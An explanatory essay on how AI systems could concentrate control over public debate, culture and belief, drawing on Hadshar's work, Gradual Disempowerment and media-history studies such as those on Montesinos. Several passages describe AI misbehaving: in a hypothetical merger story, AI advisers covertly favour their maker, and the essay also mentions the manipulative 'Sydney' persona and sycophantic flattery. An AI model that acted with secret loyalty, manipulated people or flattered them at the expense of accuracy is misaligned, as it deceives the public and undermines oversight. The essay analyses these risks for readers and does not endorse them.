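# Control of culture, identity and public debate through AI: the risk of concentrated power

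## What the worry is about and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now choose, summarise and write a growing share of what people read, and more than a billion people ask them questions. Researchers in AI governance, the field that studies how societies should direct and restrain the technology, want to know how this affects a society's beliefs. They worry that a small group, such as the heads of an AI company or of a government, might use the systems to steer what everyone else believes. They also worry that the systems might weaken a society's shared knowledge even though nobody wants that to happen. Writers on the subject disagree about how likely either outcome is, and about whether it belongs with the gravest risks from AI or with the ordinary troubles of a new medium.

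### One question on three screens

Suppose a city council is considering a cap on rents, and a resident is trying to decide whether to support it. Over one evening, she reads about it in her social media feed, in search results and in a chatbot's answers.

A recommender system orders the feed. This software ranks posts, videos or articles for each user, usually by predicting how the user will react to them. The first item she sees is a video of a tenant describing an eviction. A landlord's post about why he would sell his two flats if the cap passed is forty places lower, and she stops scrolling before she reaches it. The platform's owner set a goal for the ranking, perhaps time spent in the app or the number of replies, and engineers turned that goal into a formula. Nobody at the company compared the two posts. With a different goal, the landlord's post might have ranked above the tenant's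 video. The owner can change the goal next week, and she couldn't tell from her screen.

Next she types "do rent caps work" into a search engine. Above the usual links is a short summary. A large language model, an AI system that learns to produce text by training on large amounts of it, has just written the summary from a handful of web pages. Suppose one page reports on tenants who kept their homes under a cap elsewhere, and another on flats that owners withdrew from the market. Both findings may be sound. The search company's engineers decided how the software picks pages and how short the summary must be, so they influenced which finding comes first and which gets half a clause at the end. Readers can still check the links, but a reader in a hurry will stop at the summary.

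More people influence the chatbot's answer when she asks whether she should support the cap. The model behind the chatbot learned what people say about rents from its training data, so the writers of those texts and the developer who collected them had an early influence. A newspaper that blocks AI companies from accessing its articles may be missing from the data, while a campaign group that posts every leaflet online is there in full. The developer then shapes how the model answers through a second stage called post-training, which can teach it to give a verdict, lay out the case on each side or decline. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues point out in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a working draft from March 2026, that such choices are not politically neutral, because they affect which viewpoints a model expresses and whose values end up in public infrastructure.

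The operator, the business that offers the chatbot to the public, also influences the answer. It may be the developer or one of the developer's customers. The operator writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the chatbot receives before a conversation and that users usually do not see. If a tenants' union and an estate agency built chatbots on the same model, one line in each system prompt might be enough to make their answers differ in emphasis. The resident has some influence too, because she can ask for the landlords' case, ask for sources, or complain that the answer is one-sided and get another, which she could not do with television.

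### Gatekeepers before AI

Editors and officials made choices of this kind long before language models existed. Media researchers call them gatekeepers because they decide which messages reach the public. Each new medium has changed who the gatekeepers are.

Before printing, a scribe had to copy every text by hand. The press, which spread across Europe from the 1450s, let anyone who could pay a printer reach thousands of strangers. Rulers responded with licences and censors. Where these controls weakened, as in England after its licensing law lapsed in 1695, printers decided what to publish, and later newspaper proprietors and their editors did. Broadcasting concentrated control again. From the 1920s, one broadcast could reach a whole country at once, including people who could not read, but there were few usable frequencies and governments decided who got a licence. In many countries, a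 handful of networks or one public broadcaster chose what everybody heard. A renter in 1970 might have learned about a rent cap from an evening news report that gave the tenants' and landlords' spokesmen a minute each, and her neighbours would have seen the same report.

Social media let a tenant with a phone publish without a press or a licence. Publishing became nearly free, but attention was still hard to get, and the companies that rank the feeds gained the power to direct it. Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, describes this as a shift from television networks and media outlets to feeds that reward engagement rather than accuracy.

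Printers, networks and platforms mostly pass on what some person wrote or said, but a chatbot's developer supplies a machine that composes the message itself, for one reader, in private. A rival paper can quote an unfair editorial and attack it, but nobody except the renter sees what the chatbot told her about rents. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, by Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) at Google and its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, describes systems that go further, called epistemic AI agents. "Epistemic" means having to do with knowledge. The paper defines these agents as systems that pursue goals such as understanding or avoiding error without sustained human input, and that actively shape what people around them know. They might work as journalists, educators or archivists. As archivists, they would reorganise stores of knowledge and so affect what later generations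 can find. This is a forecast, which the paper makes conditional on how much autonomy people grant the systems and how well the systems perform.

### How many people use chatbots

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, counts weekly users. In September 2026 its finance chief wrote that the company's products had more than one billion (Friar 2026, *The Work Now Within Reach*), and by the end of that month the company was citing 1.2 billion (The News in Data, *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*). Google and Meta count monthly users, which gives a larger number for the same amount of use. Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced in October that the Gemini app had passed one billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier (Rijo 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, citing the company's results). Meta announced a billion monthly users for Meta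 AI in May 2025 and has given no total since. Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, had 117 million in March 2026. Anthropic publishes no count for Claude.

Companies have reasons to count their users generously, so their figures may be too high. The only independent estimate that covers several companies comes from the analytics firm Sensor Tower, which applies the same method to every app. In May 2026, it estimated that Gemini had 662 million monthly users, while Google was announcing 900 million. It also estimated about 1.1 billion for ChatGPT and about 245 million for Claude.

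Shares of use are more directly relevant to the fear that a few companies could dominate what people learn. Rijo reports figures from Comscore, a measurement company, on the questions and requests that Americans typed into seven assistants. Between January and June 2026, ChatGPT's share fell from 70% to 50%, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%. Comscore did not disclose its panel sizes or margins of error. If the figures are accurate, two companies handled four in five requests by June, which is a very concentrated market. However, the leader lost 20 percentage points in half a year, so its users were evidently free to leave.

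Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*, a survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that 49% used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024 (when the question was worded slightly differently), and that 24% used one every day. The most common purpose was searching for information, at 42% of all adults, while only 13% used a chatbot to get news. A conversation like the renter's is therefore probably not typical, though a question about rent caps could count as either a search for information or news, and the survey cannot separate the two. Among adults under 50, 57% used ChatGPT, compared with 28% of those aged 50 and over.

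Search summaries reach more people than chatbots. In the same survey, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and another 10% were not sure whether they had. Some of those readers must never have opened a chatbot, and saw AI text without looking for it because a search company put it above the links. Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that AI Mode, the part of Google Search in which a model answers at length, had more than one billion monthly users.

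### Culture, identity and public debate

Public debate here means the exchange of claims and arguments through which people settle common questions, such as whether to cap rents. AI can enter that exchange through crude deception. In January 2024, days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, automated phone calls used an AI-made imitation of Joe Biden's voice to urge people to "save their vote" for November. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite an estimate that the calls reached 25,000 voters. AI can also enter public debate without deceiving anyone, as it did when the renter asked for advice.

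Culture is wider, covering the stories, words, customs and art that a population shares and uses to make sense of life. If parents in many countries ask the same chatbot for a bedtime story, their children may grow up with similar heroes and endings, even where their grandparents told different tales. Marchal and colleagues expect that AI systems could, by creating literature and art, introduce new metaphors and archetypes that change how societies interpret meaning and value.

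Identity means a person's sense of who they are and which groups they belong to. A student from a devout family might talk with a companion chatbot every night for a year about whether he still believes. Whatever he decides, the developer's choices about how the chatbot responds to doubt will have played some part. Few people use chatbots this way so far. In Pew's survey, 10% of adults turned to them for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship.

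Culture, identity and public debate overlap. Whether a renter thinks of herself as a tenant or as a future homeowner affects how she hears every argument about a rent cap, and that idea of herself comes from the culture around her.

### Control, concentration and catastrophe

*Epistemic control* is the power to shape what large numbers of people know, believe and are able to find out. If a search company dropped eviction figures from all its summaries, most people would never come across them, and the company would not have to persuade anyone. This control comes in degrees, and a national newspaper editor has always had some. A person or company can have it without abusing it.

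*Power concentration* is a shift of important decisions to a small group that others can no longer check. A company may answer half a country's questions without concentrating power in this sense, if it still faces rivals, courts, regulators and customers who can leave. Epistemic control can help a group escape such checks, since people have trouble opposing what they cannot find out about, but money or force can also do this. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe how power can concentrate without censorship. Governments and companies have had to listen to ordinary people partly because they needed people's work, thinking and participation. As AI substitutes for these, citizens lose leverage in several areas at once.

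*Structural risk* is harm from the way a technology changes incentives and institutions, with no single misuse or accident to blame. An example from the same draft also fits the rent cap. The council invites residents to write in. Its officials have always taken a long, well-argued letter as a rough sign that the writer knew the subject and cared about it, because such a letter took an evening to write. Now most residents draft their letters with a chatbot, which takes a minute. Even if the council checks everyone's identity, so that no letter is fake, and neither the residents nor the chatbot's developer do anything wrong, the officials can still misread what the public wants, because a well-argued letter is no longer a reliable sign of knowledge or concern.

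*Catastrophic risk* is the possibility of very large harm to a whole society or to humanity that is hard or impossible to reverse. The council's trouble with its letters is not catastrophic, because it affects one decision in one city, and next year the officials can hold hearings or survey a random sample of residents. "Structural" describes how a harm comes about and "catastrophic" describes how large and lasting it is, so a harm can be one without being the other. If a ruler deliberately used AI to shut down all opposition for good, for example, the harm would be catastrophic but not structural, because the ruler would clearly be responsible for it.

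Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues place systemic risks, which are "severe but not necessarily irreversible", between harms to individuals and existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or its control over its own future. The line between systemic and existential risks is hard to draw, and their draft is somewhat inconsistent about it. An example is gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI takes over the work that gave people that influence. In one passage they cite research on this process as recognition that not all risks are catastrophic, but in a later passage they list it among the existential risks. Both descriptions are defensible, since a process can do modest damage for years and still become irreversible.

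Much then depends on whether a society can still notice and correct its mistakes. A council that misreads the letters it receives can find out from a local newspaper, a court case or the next election. If AI weakened those too, the mistake could go uncorrected even after everyone who made it was gone.

There are roughly four views on how likely that is. Some fear that a few people at the head of a company or a state could use AI to control information and take power that nobody could win back. Others expect shared understanding to decline without any plot, through many separate decisions, most of them reasonable. Sceptics reply that AI will change opinion and culture only a little, because people hold on to their views and have lived through persuasive new media before. Others, including Kotran, suspect that chatbots may improve public debate by bringing expert knowledge to more people and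 drawing opinion away from the extremes.

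## The view that a few people could use AI to control information and take power

Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, makes the fullest case for this view in *Extreme power concentration*, written for the careers advice group 80,000 Hours. She worries that a handful of people could end up making all the important decisions about the future. Unchecked rulers have done terrible things before (the Khmer Rouge murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979), and she thinks rulers whose armies and economies ran on AI would be much harder to remove. Even kind rulers would leave almost everyone else without a say.

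Elections might continue even if a few people took power. In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Hadshar described a United States that still holds elections. The parties pick candidates with the help of big technology companies' biased AI systems. The candidates compete to offer the best state handouts, and voters go along with it because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs settle foreign policy, decide what to invest in and influence what everybody believes.

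### Why rulers would need fewer people

Large projects need many willing people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon employs 1.5 million. A general who plans a coup needs soldiers who will follow orders and officials who won't obstruct them. Any of these people can refuse, which limits what a leader can attempt. If AI systems could do the work, a leader could have them trained to obey and buy computing power to run as many copies as the money allowed. Workers would lose their leverage, since a strike would cost their employers nothing.

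Governments might also lose a selfish reason to look after their citizens, who now pay most of the taxes. Hadshar compares this with states that live on oil, which she estimates supplies roughly 30% of state revenue in Norway and 70% in the Gulf states. Norway has stayed democratic, perhaps because its institutions were already strong when the oil money arrived, or perhaps because 30% is not enough to free a government from its taxpayers. If strong institutions are the reason, established democracies could expect to survive automation. They could not count on surviving if the reason is oil's limited share of revenue, because Hadshar expects AI to supply nearly all revenue eventually.

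None of this would concentrate power if everyone had an equal share of AI labour, but Hadshar expects very unequal shares, because rich actors can buy more computing power and companies keep some of their best models to themselves. A company that automated AI research might also pull far ahead of its rivals through an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI systems builds a better one. A few companies already dominate the hardware. According to Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Nvidia had 83% of the market for AI chips by value in early 2026, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google controlled over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Still, Amazon, Microsoft and Google compete with one another, and selling chips does not let Nvidia decide what its customers'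 chatbots tell people.

The argument depends on AI becoming much more capable. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that if AI never advanced beyond its late-2025 level, she would expect only moderate concentration of power, within the historical range.

### How people might fail to notice

Nearly everyone would lose from such an outcome, including most people who are powerful now, so one would expect them to stop it. Hadshar doubts they would, mainly because of *epistemic interference*, which means weakening people's ability to understand events and coordinate in their own interest, whether on purpose or as a side effect. She says this could happen through secrecy, the speed of change, biased AI advisers and persuasion campaigns. An invented story about a company merger shows how most of these might work together.

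The story begins in 2029, when an American company called Apex AI automates AI research. The government fears that China will overtake the United States, so it puts all American AI development under a classified council and gives Apex three of the nine seats. From then on, outsiders cannot easily find out what the best systems can do or who directs them. Some of this secrecy may be in good faith, since it can be hard to describe a new capability without leaking sensitive information.

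Events then move too fast for most people to follow. By 2032, AI companies generate most federal tax revenue, unemployment is rising, and the council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers. Even if nobody hid anything, perhaps only the people with the best systems could work out what was happening.

Apex now wants to merge with a rival, Paradox AI, which would give the combined company 60% of the computing power behind American AI. The president proposes to block the merger. The council's AI systems, which run on Apex's technology and covertly favour Apex, forecast economic collapse if the president goes ahead. Ordinary people ask their AI advisers about the merger, but these are mostly weaker versions of Apex's or Paradox's models. They argue persuasively that the merger serves the national interest, and the president's proposal quietly fails. Advisers could become biased in this way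 because someone at the company made them secretly loyal, or because nobody checked whether their training had led them to favour the company's interests.

Persuasion campaigns hardly feature in the story. Hadshar's example is an AI-run campaign that lobbies each member of Congress individually, offering money and superhuman help in the next election. She says it is not yet clear how well this would work, because people's defences may already be quite good.

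Besides friendly chatbots, Apex benefits from seats on the council, a government that depends on AI companies for revenue, and a rivalry with China that makes caution look dangerous. The merger might have gone through even if its advisers had been perfectly fair. Hadshar seems to agree, writing that epistemic interference alone probably would not lead to extreme concentration of power. She expects it to combine with wealth and with *power grabs*, in which someone uses AI to seize control of an institution. She also calls epistemic interference the least studied of the three.

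The citizens in the story also have less choice than chatbot users have now. According to the estimate in the previous section, ChatGPT lost 20 percentage points of American use to its rivals in half a year. Someone who suspected ChatGPT of favouring a merger could ask Gemini or Claude the same question. Biased advisers could mislead a whole public only if the popular ones shared the bias or most people consulted just one.

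In the interview, Qureshi also doubted that people would trust a chatbot on the subject of its own maker. Qureshi cited a study, co-written by the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, which found that most people still get their news from trusted mainstream sources and are harder to persuade of falsehoods than one might think. Hadshar doesn't expect those habits to last, because she thinks the volume of information will force people to let AI filter it for them. She concedes that people might abandon an obviously biased system, so she worries more about bias that is too mild to drive them away. She also thinks that some small groups, such as journalists and Supreme Court judges, matter more than the general public, and asks where they will get their information in ten or twenty years. This makes her claim easier to believe, because a company that could mislead the few people whose job is to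 check on it would not have to fool a whole nation.

### What Montesinos paid for television

Control of information has helped people take and keep power before, including in Peru. Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran the intelligence service under President Alberto Fujimori in the 1990s, kept the elections, courts and private media in place but bribed the people in them. He kept contracts, signed receipts and videotapes. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records to work out what he paid between 1998 and 2000, when he was trying to get Fujimori a third term.

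| Who took the bribes | Usual monthly bribe | Total per month |
|---|---|---|
| Senior judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | about $250,000 (partly a guess) |
| Politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 | under $300,000 |
| The three main private television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million | over $3 million for all channels |

One channel signed a contract worth half a million dollars a month that let Montesinos review each day's news before it aired. The contract also barred the channel from mentioning candidates without his written approval.

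The owners of television channels were richer than judges, so a few thousand dollars might not have impressed them. But they were also deep in debt, and McMillan and Zoido think other reasons mattered more, including bargaining power. In 2000, Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress and needed ten more for a majority. Montesinos paid twelve opposition members to switch sides and another five to stay where they were and inform for him. He had 69 to choose from, so if one asked for too much, he could go to another. But he needed every widely watched television channel, because a single holdout could broadcast the story he wanted to hide, so each owner could demand a high price.

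The other reason is that politicians and judges rely on publicity. A citizen who learns of a crime by the government has little reason to protest alone. When television reports the crime, millions of people hear of it at once, and each knows that the others have heard. Without television coverage, an opposition candidate can hold a press conference that hardly anyone hears about. Montesinos said "It never existed" of one that only a small cable station aired.

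McMillan and Zoido express this as a formula, in which *V*(*M*, *J*) is the value to Montesinos of his control. *M* is 1 if he controls the media and 0 if he does not, and *J* is defined the same way for the judiciary. They claim that *V*(1, 1) > *V*(1, 0) > 0, while *V*(0, 1) = 0. In other words, controlling the media alone was worth something to him, controlling the judiciary as well was worth more, and controlling the judiciary without the media was worth nothing.

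The bribes show how much influence Montesinos believed television had over Peruvians, and he may have been wrong. He certainly misjudged Channel N, the cable station that aired the press conference, which took no bribes. It had only tens of thousands of subscribers, and he may have thought it too small to matter. In September 2000, it repeatedly showed a tape of him paying a congressman $15,000. Activists put up large screens in the streets for people who didn't subscribe, and the bigger channels then broadcast the tape too. Fujimori later fled to Japan and resigned by fax.

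Montesinos also used force when money failed. Baruch Ivcher, who owned the second-largest channel, said he turned down an offer of $19 million in exchange for a veto over his news programmes. After the channel aired reports on torture and on Montesinos's income, the government stripped Ivcher of his citizenship. The law barred foreigners from owning television channels, so a compliant judge gave Ivcher's channel to friendlier shareholders.

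Exposure also doesn't always bring a government down. In Ukraine, also in 2000, an opposition politician released recordings of President Leonid Kuchma ordering officials to harass opponents and manipulate votes. Thousands protested, but Kuchma waited until the protests stopped. McMillan and Zoido suggest that Fujimori was already weak, because the economy had slowed and he had just won a blatantly rigged election.

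Someone who tried to rule through chatbots would face the same problem Montesinos had with television. One popular assistant that gave truthful answers could undo the influence of the others, so the ruler would have to control all of them or get any they didn't control off the market.

### Broadcasts and votes

*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) measures how radio affected elections, using two abrupt changes in what German stations broadcast. Until 1929, radio carried little politics. The Weimar government then added political news that favoured its own side, and kept the Nazis and Communists off the air. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the Nazis took over the same stations. Adena and colleagues estimated the signal strength in each locality from the position and power of the transmitters, then compared how votes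 changed in places with better and worse reception.

Radio worked against the Nazis while their opponents ran it. Adena and colleagues estimate that, without radio, the Nazis would have won 22.3% of the vote in September 1930 instead of 18.2%. By March 1933, after five weeks of Nazi broadcasts, they estimate that radio was helping the party, which won 43.9% of the vote and would have won 41.0% without it. That 2.9-point difference is about a quarter of the party's gain since the November 1932 election.

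However, Hitler gained control of the radio only after President Hindenburg appointed him chancellor, following negotiations among politicians. Before the March vote, his government also went beyond propaganda by suspending civil liberties and arresting Communist leaders. Propaganda had limits even under the dictatorship. Nazi radio led to more denunciations of Jews in places with a long history of antisemitism, but to fewer in places where there had been little.

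*Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) studied Russia's 1999 parliamentary elections. Only one national television channel was independent of the government, and about a quarter of the population could not receive it. The paper compared areas with and without the signal and found that the channel cut the government party's vote by 8.9 percentage points, raised the combined vote of the main opposition parties by 6.3 points, and lowered turnout by 3.8 points.

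Both studies assume that, after statistical adjustment, places with good and bad reception were otherwise alike. If so, a broadcaster could shift the vote by three to nine points, which is enough to decide a close election but far less than control over what a country believes. Voters also had few other stations at the time, so the estimates cannot be applied directly to chatbots.

### Would an informed public be enough?

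In *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration*, Hadshar (2026) argues that if hiding the truth helps people take power, making the truth easier to find should hinder them. She wrote the note in half an hour and says she is arguing one side and leaving the other to sceptics.

She starts from Riedl and colleagues' classification of four ways democracies have decayed. A strong party may capture the legislature, a populist president may override other institutions by appealing directly to voters, a leader may grab power while the opposition is weak, or political and business elites may collude. The first two require a majority. She argues that if voters understood their own interests, a leader would struggle to win a majority for a plan that harmed them. Courts and legislatures would also be more likely to resist, because they respond to public opinion. She adds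 that not everyone needs to be well informed, because better tools for even a few journalists, lawyers or officials could make a difference.

Her historical evidence is weaker than it first appears. She cites Boese and colleagues, who find that freedom of expression and the freedoms of civil society are usually the first to go when a democracy declines. But she also cites scholars who think other things happen first, such as the capture of courts and law enforcement. If those scholars are right, rulers may often silence the press with power they already have.

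Sceptics can therefore answer that force and money matter more than control of information. The Peruvian government took Ivcher's channel even though he had refused to sell his news coverage, and Kuchma stayed in office although Ukrainians had read what he said. Hadshar concedes that a very powerful executive could present the public with a *fait accompli*, or collude with rich private actors against it, even if people understood exactly what was happening. She asks in reply why a well-informed public would have let the executive become so strong.

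Some of her other arguments strengthen the sceptics' case. She expects that once AI runs the army and the economy, strikes and uprisings will no longer threaten those in power. Citizens could then be fully informed and still be helpless. Public knowledge can protect them only while they can still withhold their labour or refuse to fight, so they would have to act on it before machines replaced the workers and soldiers.

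But whether force succeeds often depends on what people believe. In 1967, 60 soldiers deposed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey, now Benin. A force that small wins if the rest of the army stands aside, which soldiers may do because they think the coup has already succeeded. This is why the scholar Naunihal Singh describes coups as coordination games. So someone might take power with a small automated force and control of the news, even if neither would be enough alone.

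Researchers who take the danger seriously disagree about which parts of it matter most. Tom Davidson, Hadshar's colleague at Forethought, considers power grabs more central than she does, while she gives more weight to economics and public understanding. If she had to pick one area to work on, it would be public understanding, because it helps against all the routes to power. That is a good reason to work on it, but it doesn't show that control of information is the most likely route.

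### Could power stay spread out?

Hadshar lists several reasons why power might stay distributed without any special effort. AI might be worse at persuasion or research than people expect. If automated research speeds up progress only a little, no company will get far ahead. Courts, legislatures, voters and the media will defend the power they have, and governments may tax the gains and share them out. Would-be rulers may also hesitate to use AI systems that could turn on them.

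She replies that people could take power in some ways even if no company pulled far ahead of its rivals. For example, if several evenly matched firms sold AI systems to an army, the head of state could have all the systems made loyal to him or her personally. Competition between the firms would not prevent this unless every firm refused. The heads of several companies could also hold too much power as a group.

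Hadshar also points out that people may not defend their own power, because they often fail to act on dangers that threaten them all. A war scare or mass unemployment might distract them. The rich might also accept a great deal of money in exchange for political rights that they, or their children, would later miss. These replies show that competition and self-interest are not guaranteed safeguards, but Hadshar does not estimate how likely both are to fail.

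Another objection is that although AI may concentrate power, this could have some benefits. A single AI developer would have no rivals to race against, so it would have less reason to skimp on safety. If one country held all the power, great powers could not go to war with each other. And if only one group had the most dangerous systems, fewer people could use them to make biological weapons.

80,000 Hours takes these benefits seriously but replies that there are other ways to get them, such as regulation, agreements between countries and better technical safety. The struggle for total power could also be the most dangerous part, because every contender would fear losing for good and might take reckless risks to avoid it. Some safeguards address both concentrated power and other risks from AI. For example, an audit for hidden objectives in a model can catch both a secret loyalty to its maker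 and a goal that nobody intended. Overall, 80,000 Hours says it isn't clear whether concentrated power would reduce or increase the other risks from AI.

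## The view that shared understanding could decline without anyone intending it

Hadshar's story about Apex depends on a company that wants more power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could lose its influence over the economy, the state and culture even if nobody tried to take it. People steer all three partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But like Hadshar, Kulveit and colleagues think that institutions serve people largely because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. They extend this argument to culture, which has also depended on people.

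### Why culture has needed people

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a kind of evolution, in which recipes, customs and beliefs compete to spread. Some spread because they help people, like a good way of storing grain. Others spread by exploiting people's weaknesses, like a chain letter that threatens bad luck to anyone who throws it away. Both kinds need people to carry them, which has limited the damage the harmful ones do. A belief that ruined the people who held it usually died out when their community lost ground to its neighbours. This protection is weak, since many cruel customs have lasted for centuries.

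Earlier technologies such as the printing press changed how culture spread, but people still made it and enjoyed it. AI can write a story, recommend it, and summarise it for another AI system, so some ideas might spread because machines handle them easily. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes manipulative character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers reported them, and the reports entered the training data of later models. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company, would behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, and people still did much of the selecting, sharing the conversations because they found them gripping.

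AI could also speed up cultural change. A system that tested thousands of slogans or conspiracy theories could find the most gripping ones before people learned to distrust them, as they slowly learned to distrust spam. People would also have good reasons to let AI into their lives. For example, a companion chatbot can reply patiently at three in the morning, when few friends would. As more conversation and entertainment passed through AI, doing without it would become harder, just as it is hard to go to court without a lawyer.

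In the milder outcome, human culture flourishes but stops mattering much. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but little influence over the states they live in. In the extreme outcome, an ideology that harmed people could last indefinitely, because AI systems would keep it going without human believers.

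The extreme outcome requires far more automation than the milder one. If the members of a community neglect their work and their children for artificial companions, the community will lose ground to its neighbours as long as it depends on their work. Competition of this kind has long protected against such neglect, and it will stop doing so only if machines keep the community rich and well defended anyway. The argument for the extreme outcome therefore depends on an economic forecast, which the behaviour of today's chatbots cannot confirm.

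### How trouble could spread between culture, economy and state

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, the state and culture can influence one another for harm as easily as for good. A healthy state might therefore fail to restrain a harmful economy, or a healthy culture to restrain the state. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to shape both policy and attitudes to smoking. AI companies could likewise use their profits to win public support for replacing workers, and earn more profits as a result.

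A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would not go hungry, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes. If the government regulated AI-made films and companions to protect the public, it would gain power over what citizens could watch and say.

### Persuasion, offloading and feedback loops

*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) describes three main ways AI could damage people's collective ability to form accurate beliefs and reason well.

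One risk is persuasion and manipulation. This includes deliberate propaganda as well as unplanned harm such as sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. Training that rewards answers people like may accidentally teach a model to manipulate them. The size of the danger is uncertain. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some studies find that tailoring a message to its reader adds about three percentage points to its effect, while others find little or no difference.

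Another is cognitive offloading, which means letting a tool do one's thinking. People have long done this with calculators, but Yang and colleagues think AI makes it different in kind, since a chatbot can take over judgements as well as sums. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) distinguishes asking a system for reasons, which the user then weighs, from believing something mainly because the system endorsed it.

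The last is feedback loops. People learn from AI and write with its help, and their writing trains the next models. AI systems also learn from one another. Marchal and colleagues describe one AI system reporting the news and others taking in the report and spreading it. Yang and colleagues say such loops already make ideas more alike and might eventually split people into groups with little common ground.

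The three can strengthen one another. Suppose a search summary includes the false claim that a rent cap in another city halved the building of new flats. Many renters who have stopped checking such claims repeat it in posts. The next model is trained on those posts and presents the claim more confidently, which makes it more convincing. Nobody has lied, but a reader who does check will now find plenty of apparent confirmation.

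Yang and colleagues argue that knowledge is at risk of declining, but they do not forecast that it will. They describe how it could happen, collect early evidence for each mechanism, and warn that the damage may compound. A reader can accept all of this and think precautions are worthwhile while still expecting things to turn out well.

### Seven ways institutions could fail

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ask where such changes would damage government, which they picture as a loop. People tell institutions what they want, and institutions turn this into decisions and then explain them so that people can object. The draft lists seven failures that could weaken the loop, illustrated here with invented examples from the city considering a rent cap.

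| Failure mode | What goes wrong | In the rent-cap city |
|---|---|---|
| Belief homogenisation | Similar models narrow the ways people describe a problem | Everyone argues about the supply of flats, and hardly anyone mentions public housing |
| Belief reinforcement | Assistants that remember and please their users make views harder to revise | A landlord's chatbot answers each of his doubts with a new reason to oppose the cap |
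| Congested bureaucracy | Officials receive more than they can read | Letters pile up unopened |
| Epistemic flood | Making a plausible claim costs far less than checking it | Reporters spend a week on fake eviction videos |
| Unauditable authority | Nobody can reconstruct how an AI system reached a decision | A tenant cannot find out why software refused her housing benefit |
| Normative centralisation | A government that buys a model gets its developer's values too | The city's housing assistant follows a foreign company's rules on discussing rent strikes |
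| Power concentration | Institutions need citizens less and AI suppliers more | The council can ignore its residents but not its supplier |

Homogenisation and reinforcement could happen at once, although they seem to conflict. Two neighbours might use the same stock phrases while each becomes more certain that the other is wrong. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues do not expect AI to convert everyone to a single ideology. Media have usually influenced which issues people discuss, and in what terms, more than which side they take.

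Proponents of this view say that reinforcement of users' beliefs would become a problem for a whole society only if assistants displaced sources that used to expose people to disagreement, memory and personalisation were common, and companies profited more from keeping users than from correcting them. They also concede that recent fears about social media "filter bubbles" were overstated. That is a reason for caution about similar fears now, although a chatbot, unlike a feed, can answer a reader's objections.

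Unauditable authority has more to do with courts and regulators. A court can question an official under oath, but a model's stated reasons may not match the process that produced its answer. AI systems can also make millions of decisions, too many for anyone to review individually, and trade secrecy may prevent investigators from examining the model. Better tools for checking a model's reasoning would help with inaccurate explanations, but they wouldn't make the number of decisions manageable or give investigators access.

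Improving the models would not prevent all seven failures, and it contributes to some of them. For example, training that makes a model safe and agreeable can also narrow the ideas it expresses. Other failures, such as an overloaded consultation, would occur even with a perfect model.

### Too many good letters

Suppose a national government consults the public on rent caps, and the law requires officials to consider every comment. Eight officials can each read 50 comments a day, so they can get through 16,000 in an eight-week consultation. Normally 5,000 arrive. This time, a landlords' association and a tenants' union both send their members a link to a chatbot, which asks a few questions and drafts a letter. The officials receive 200,000 comments. Every letter comes from a real person, describes that person's situation accurately and follows the rules. Reading them all would take 500 working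 days, or about two years.

Neither group could have avoided this by holding back, because the other side's letters would then have filled the pile. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call this a congestion game, like a crowded road where each driver gains by driving even though everyone would get home sooner if some stayed off.

The officials have no easy solution. Software that detects AI text fails when people edit the text lightly, and it sometimes flags letters that people wrote themselves, and the senders did nothing wrong anyway. The officials could have an AI system sort the letters into themes, but it might hide an unusual complaint under a common heading, and whoever set it up would influence who got heard. A fee or a longer form would reduce the number of letters, but a property company could manage either more easily than a tenant with two jobs.

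Floods of requests could overwhelm institutions even before chatbots. After the 2020 US election, activists sent local election offices so many requests for public records that Maricopa County, Arizona, had to move staff from running elections to finding documents. AI lowers the effort such a flood requires. *Sociopolitical risks of AI* cites studies which found that language models can generate enough submissions to overwhelm public comment systems. Those studies don't establish that agencies are already overwhelmed.

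The damage also looks partly repairable. A government can still survey a random sample, like the city council, or convene a panel of citizens chosen by lot. It would find it harder to replace the letter from one tenant who had noticed a flaw in the law that no official had seen. Research faces a similar difficulty. Singh's *Epistemic Destabilization* describes more claims than can be verified, as AI outpaces peer review.

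### How moderate harms could add up

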